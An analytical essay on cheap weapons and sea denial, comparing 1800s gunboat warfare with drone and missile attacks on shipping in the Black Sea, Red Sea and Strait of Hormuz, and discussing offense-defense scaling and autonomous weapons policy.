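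British operations at sea are better evidence. The British took Danish merchant ships and privateers throughout the war, often without firing a shot, and landed on Danish islands for water and cattle. They also blockaded the route between Denmark and Norway, which needed Danish grain. Early in 1810 the Danes stopped sending supply ships to Norway. In February 1811 they tried to retake the island of Anholt with gunboats and nearly 1,000 men, but failed with heavy losses. Denmark-Norway had also built a new frigate, the *Najaden*, so its navy evidently wanted something besides gunboats. A British squadron destroyed the frigate in July 1812.

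The gunboats were good at sea denial, partly because a force that only wants to keep an enemy out can choose when to fight. The Danes could wait in harbour until the wind dropped, attack one convoy and let the next three go by. Sea control is harder because the enemy decides when to attack. A supply ship bound for Norway had to cross more than 100 kilometres of open sea and get past any British ships in its way.

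The Danes controlled a few places, such as the shallows inside Møn, where gunboats escorted the capital's grain, but their control did not extend into deep water.

### The blockade of the United States

American gunboats had a similar record. They protected small trading vessels along parts of the coast, but American exports still fell from $45 million in 1811 to $7 million in 1814, according to an article on the war by the U.S. Naval Institute.

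Roosevelt explained in *On the Ocean* why nothing in the American navy could lift the blockade. Each British squadron generally included a 74-gun ship or a razee, a ship of the line with its top deck cut off, and these were too heavy for any American ship to fight. This partly excuses the decision to build gunboats, because the eight to ten frigates that the country could have bought for the same money would have faced the same 74s, and Britain had 152 ships of the line in 1810. The frigate *Constellation* spent the war blockaded at Norfolk.

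American privateers and warships did much more damage to British trade. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, counted 1,175 British merchant ships lost, of which the British recaptured 373. Yet British trade was higher in 1814 than in 1811. Insurance rates rose on some routes but stayed steady overall. Raiders can therefore take 800 ships and still not achieve sea denial if the enemy has enough ships and money to bear the losses.

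The British didn't have perfect control either. Admiral Warren complained in December 1813 that fast schooners kept slipping out of the Chesapeake on dark, windy nights, whatever his ships did.

### The Russian fleet's retreat

Ukraine had almost no navy when Russia invaded in 2022, and it scuttled its only frigate to keep the Russians from taking it. Russia had about 49 warships and seven submarines in the Black Sea. *Ukraine Defeated Putin’s Black Sea Fleet* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) estimates that Ukraine has destroyed or badly damaged 30 percent of them. *The Battered Russian Black Sea Fleet* (Axe, 2026) counts 20 of 60 large ships sunk or damaged, about the same share.

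In the autumn of 2023 Russia moved its main warships from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, more than 300 kilometres from the front. PLITKA's *The Novorossiysk Trap*, an analysis of satellite pictures, attributes the move to cruise missiles, which had burned out a landing ship and a submarine in dock that September. Missiles therefore did more than cheap drone boats to cause the biggest Russian withdrawal, although the boats later made returning dangerous.

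Ukraine then struck Novorossiysk four times between March and August 2026. A picture from 19 August shows burn marks around the missile launchers of both frigates there. (PLITKA dates the long fire on the *Admiral Essen* to the first strike, on 2 March, while other accounts put it in April.)

The fleet is still dangerous to Ukraine. On 20 November, by Axe's account, up to three of its ships fired 22 cruise missiles in a barrage that hit power plants and bridges. Ukraine has largely kept Russian warships out of the western Black Sea, but they can fire across it from the east.

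### Grain ships in the Black Sea

For almost three years the Russian retreat helped Ukrainian trade. From August 2023 merchant ships used a corridor along the western shore, much of it in Romanian and Bulgarian waters. Russia attacked only seven ships in the corridor in all of 2024, according to *Reaping what they sow* (Epureanu and Mereminskaya, 2026). The main ports had closed again by September 2026, when Smart and Pfarrer still credited Ukraine with reopening commercial shipping.

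MarineLink's *Global Grain Shipments Fall as Black Sea Attacks Escalate* (2026) dates the change to 6 July, when Ukraine began attacking Russian-linked ships in the Sea of Azov. Russia had been attacking more ships and ports since the previous autumn, and after 6 July it attacked many more. For July alone, the Ukrainian government counted 22 attacks on ships in the corridor and 35 on ships in port.

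By 23 July shipowners had suspended visits to Ukrainian ports for farm exports, according to Al-Monitor's *Shipowners halt vessel calls for farm exports at Ukraine's Black Sea ports* (2026). No Russian warship had to stop them. By 19 August more than 97 percent of Russian and Ukrainian grain export capacity in the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov had shut down, according to gCaptain's *Russia and Ukraine's Black Sea Grain Exports Grind to a Virtual Halt* (2026).

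Each country had largely kept the other from using the sea. Ukraine proposed that both stop attacking ships, but Russia refused.

Ukraine and Russia have both found other export routes. In August Ukraine was sending most of its grain by rail or through Danube ports. If its Black Sea ports stay closed, it expects to export 24.6 million tons this season, down 35 percent from 38 million (Good, 2026, *Black Sea Port Blockages Threaten Ukraine's Next Grain Crop*). Russia expects its exports to fall by nearly a third, to about 40 million tons. It has moved most of them to other ports, including some on the Baltic, where ice could cut grain shipments from its northwest by 20 to 25 percent this winter (Good, 2026, *Winter Ice Threatens Russia's Rerouted Grain Exports*). The losses are similar in proportion, but Ukraine has fewer alternative routes. Its agriculture minister has warned that the 2027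 harvest could halve if farmers plant less.

Counts of the attacks differ widely. Epureanu and Mereminskaya cite an estimate of more than 570 vessels struck in the Black Sea in 2026, with at least 40 sailors killed. Jassem (2026) reports 65 attacks for the year up to late November in *Russia-Ukraine war increasingly expanding out to sea*, even though that count includes the Mediterranean. The smaller count may leave out ships hit in port and small vessels in the Sea of Azov. Ukraine's drone forces claimed 300 hits by late September, most of them in July.

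The attacks have also spread to the neighbours' waters. A wheat ship that sank off Bulgaria on 16 November was the 17th vessel attacked near Bulgaria and Romania since mid-July, according to MarineLink's *Cargo Ship Offshore Bulgaria Sinks After Drone Strike* (2026). In the days before, Russia had launched its first large-scale attacks inside Romanian territorial waters, according to *Rocking the boat* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW. The corridor had depended partly on Russia's reluctance to attack ships so close to NATO members, and sinking Russian warships could not guarantee that reluctance.

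### The Red Sea and Hormuz

The Houthis did not need to hit a warship to disrupt trade. By July 2025 they had sunk four merchant ships and attacked more than a hundred. Most large container lines sent their ships around Africa, and the Suez Canal's revenue fell from more than $10 billion in 2023 to about $4 billion in 2024.

Insurance explains how so few sinkings could have such an effect. At the worst moments, insuring one passage through the Red Sea cost around 1 percent of the ship's value. For a ship worth $100 million that is $1 million, roughly what the extra fuel for a round trip by way of Africa is commonly estimated to cost. When the premium matches the cost of the detour, an owner has little reason to take the risk, even if 99 ships in 100 would get through.

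Neither side fully controls the Strait of Hormuz. In one week in November, 308 ships passed through, or 44 a day, about 65 percent below normal (Schuler (2026), in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*). That figure comes from UKMTO, a British naval office that tracks attacks on shipping, and includes American reports it could not verify. In its latest reporting period, UKMTO also recorded seven attacks on tankers in the region but no sinkings.

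Other trackers put traffic as low as 4 to 6 percent of normal, among them hormuz.now's *Is the Strait of Hormuz Open?* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). They count only ships that broadcast their position, and many captains now switch their transponders off, so the UKMTO figure is probably closer to the truth.

Oil has recovered better than shipping as a whole. Gulf exports in October were only 26 percent below their pre-war level, partly because Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can pump crude to ports outside the strait. Those ports carry their own risks, and the cost of insuring a tanker that loads at Saudi Arabia's main Red Sea port tripled within weeks in September (Saul, *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle*, 2026). In Hormuz, tanker traffic rose in November despite more attacks, while freight and insurance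 costs climbed to near their wartime highs (gCaptain, *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase*, 2026).

Iran may have gained some control over other countries' trade, which is more useful to it than blocking passage, while the American blockade restricts Iran's own trade. Iran demands that ships get its permission to pass, and owners who accept its terms seem to run less risk. Most ships that broadcast their position take the route along the Iranian coast, and most strikes since 6 July have been on the southern route that the Americans protect.

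The table puts these cases beside the blockade of 1814.

| Trade | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| American exports, 1811 and 1814 | $45 million | $7 million | 84% |
| Suez Canal revenue, 2023 and 2024 | About $10.3 billion | About $4 billion | 61% |
| Russian grain by the Black Sea and Azov, September 2025 and 2026 | 4.74 million tons | 0.3 million tons | 94% |
| Ukrainian grain through ports, same months | 2.1 million tons | 0.81 million tons | 61% |
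| Ships through Hormuz, before the war and November 2026 | About 130 a day | 44 a day | 65% |
| Gulf oil exports, before the war and October 2026 | About 25 million barrels a day | 18.4 million | 26% |

The September grain figures come from Good (2026), *Black Sea Shipping Attacks Hammer Russian and Ukrainian Grain Exports*. The falls had several causes, including missiles and mines as well as drones. Still, Britain needed ships of the line to cut American trade, while Ukraine, Russia and the Houthis have cut trade without a battle fleet. But Britain could also send its own merchant ships and armies across the water it had closed, which the Houthis could not do.

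### A hundred as soon as one

The outcome of a long war also depends on how fast each side replaces its losses. Paine thought builders could finish a hundred gunboats as quickly as one, but only "if there are hands enough".

Small drones are more like Paine's gunboats than his frigate, because many workshops can build them at once. The table compares some production rates. The Russian and Ukrainian figures come from Ukrainian officials, and all but the last row date from 2025 or early 2026, so current rates may be higher.

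| Weapon | Rate | Time to make 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor drones | More than 1,000 a day | Less than a day |
| Russian Shahed-type drones | About 2,700 a month | 11 days |
| American AIM-9X missiles | 137 a month | 7 months |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptors | About 600 a year | 20 months |
| Naval Affordable Interceptor (planned) | 500 a year | 2 years |

The American navy fired 80 SM-6 missiles during fifteen months of fighting an armed group in the Red Sea. Production is usually estimated at 125 a year, so the navy used about half of what the factory made in that time. Ukraine's shortage has been worse. Axe writes that on 20 November Ukraine had so few Patriots and other good interceptors that most of the 117 missiles got through.

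Ukraine can apparently build interceptor drones faster than Russia builds Shaheds, but navies still depend mostly on the slower rows of the table.

Ships take even longer to build, about five years for an American destroyer. Russia also can't easily replace a corvette sunk in the Black Sea with one from the Baltic, because Turkey closed the straits in 2022 to the warring countries' warships, except those returning to their home bases.

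Paine's condition that there be enough workers still matters, though today the shortage is more often of parts. Both Russian and Ukrainian drones rely heavily on foreign components, many of them Chinese. Adding workshops doesn't speed up production if they are all waiting for the same motors.

### When both sides buy more

Mass production of drones may not favour the attacker indefinitely, though people often assume it will. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), the AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models to study what happens as both sides invest more in a conflict. They concluded that growing investment may help the attacker at first and the defender later.

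Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled ground invasions and attacks on software. In the first model, if both armies are small, the defender can't guard the whole border, so the attacker can gather its troops and walk through a gap. As both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough troops to hold the whole line. In the second, a few skilled people looking for flaws may help attackers most, but if defenders search hard enough, they will find and fix nearly all the flaws first. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the same pattern might apply to uses of AI that mostly supply more of something armies already have, as cheap drones arguably do.

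An invented case shows how this could work at sea. A country divides its anti-drone guns evenly among its ten harbours. Each gun can stop one drone per attack. The enemy has as many drones as the country has guns and can attack any harbour, but no more than 40 drones can attack one place at once without getting in each other's way.

| Drones, and guns, in total | Guns at each harbour | Drones in one attack | Drones that get through |
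|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 40 | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| 100 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 200 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 400 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Adding equal numbers of drones and guns helps the attacker until each side has 40, because the attacker can send every drone to one harbour while the defender must spread its guns across ten. Beyond 40, more drones add nothing to a single attack, but more guns still strengthen every harbour.

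The result depends heavily on the limit of 40. If better coordination let 80 drones attack together, the attacker would keep gaining until both sides had 80, and the defender would need 800 guns to stop everything. If there were no limit, the defender would never catch up. Better software could therefore delay when growth starts to favour defence, perhaps for a long time.

The case also assumes that a gun costs the same as a drone. If a gun cost five times as much and both sides spent the same amount, the defender would need a budget worth 2,000 drones, instead of 400, to make every harbour safe. Many countries would run out of money before reaching that level. The case also requires both sides to keep growing at the same rate with the same technology, which rarely happens in a real war.

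Events in the Black Sea since 2024 resemble the first half of the table. Both sides have far more drones and far more ways of shooting them down than they had in 2024, and merchant ships are much worse off. The second half may not follow, because a country can keep adding guns to a harbour, but a merchant ship on the open sea needs protection that moves with it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument is a good reason not to assume the present trend will continue forever, but it can't be used to predict when the trend will reverse.

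### Who gains from cheap weapons

Ukraine and the Houthis both took on much stronger navies with little navy of their own, and many people concluded that cheap autonomous weapons would spread power to small states and armed groups. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, had already made this argument in a 2015 open letter signed by thousands of AI researchers. The letter predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no rare materials, any significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would then reach the black market.

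Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, has emphasized that a few people could launch a million weapons if the weapons need no individual supervision. No small group has had that option before. An army of that size needs a million soldiers, officers to command them, and some willingness to obey. Even Paine's 75 gunboats would have needed nearly 1,900 men.

But small forces lacked more than crews. The Houthis assembled many of their own weapons but depended on Iran for important parts. In July 2025 their Yemeni opponents intercepted about 750 tons of Iranian weapons and equipment bound for them. An armed group without such a patron would have to buy engines and explosives, and suppliers and customs officers could notice.

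It would also have to find its targets. Even Iran, a large country with a navy, struggled to hit moving warships after losing its coastal radars. Ukraine had American satellite links and Western intelligence.

The threat drones pose to shipping also depends on geography. The Houthis hold a coast beside a strait about 30 kilometres wide, through which roughly a tenth of the world's trade used to pass. A group in the Sahara with the same drones would threaten no shipping. An enemy can also bomb launch sites, though Iran's experience suggests that bombing alone rarely ends the threat.

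These limits constrain attacks on warships much more than attacks on merchant ships. A merchant ship is slow and unarmed, usually broadcasts its position, and often follows a published timetable. So armed groups on a well-placed coast have probably gained considerable power to deny the sea to merchant ships, but much less to deny it to navies. Better onboard software would make targeting somewhat easier by letting a drone search for a ship that had moved, but its operators would still need to know roughly where to send it.

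Larger states can also copy the weapons and build more of them. Ukraine used drone boats first, and very effectively. By October 2026, drone boats were sinking merchant ships off Bulgaria. Western analysts had little doubt that the boats were Russian, though Russia denied it (MarineLink, *Black Sea Maritime War Spreads as NATO Faces Growing Security Threat*, 2026). Epureanu and Mereminskaya attribute about 90 percent of the attacks on ships in the Black Sea since the start of September to Russia.
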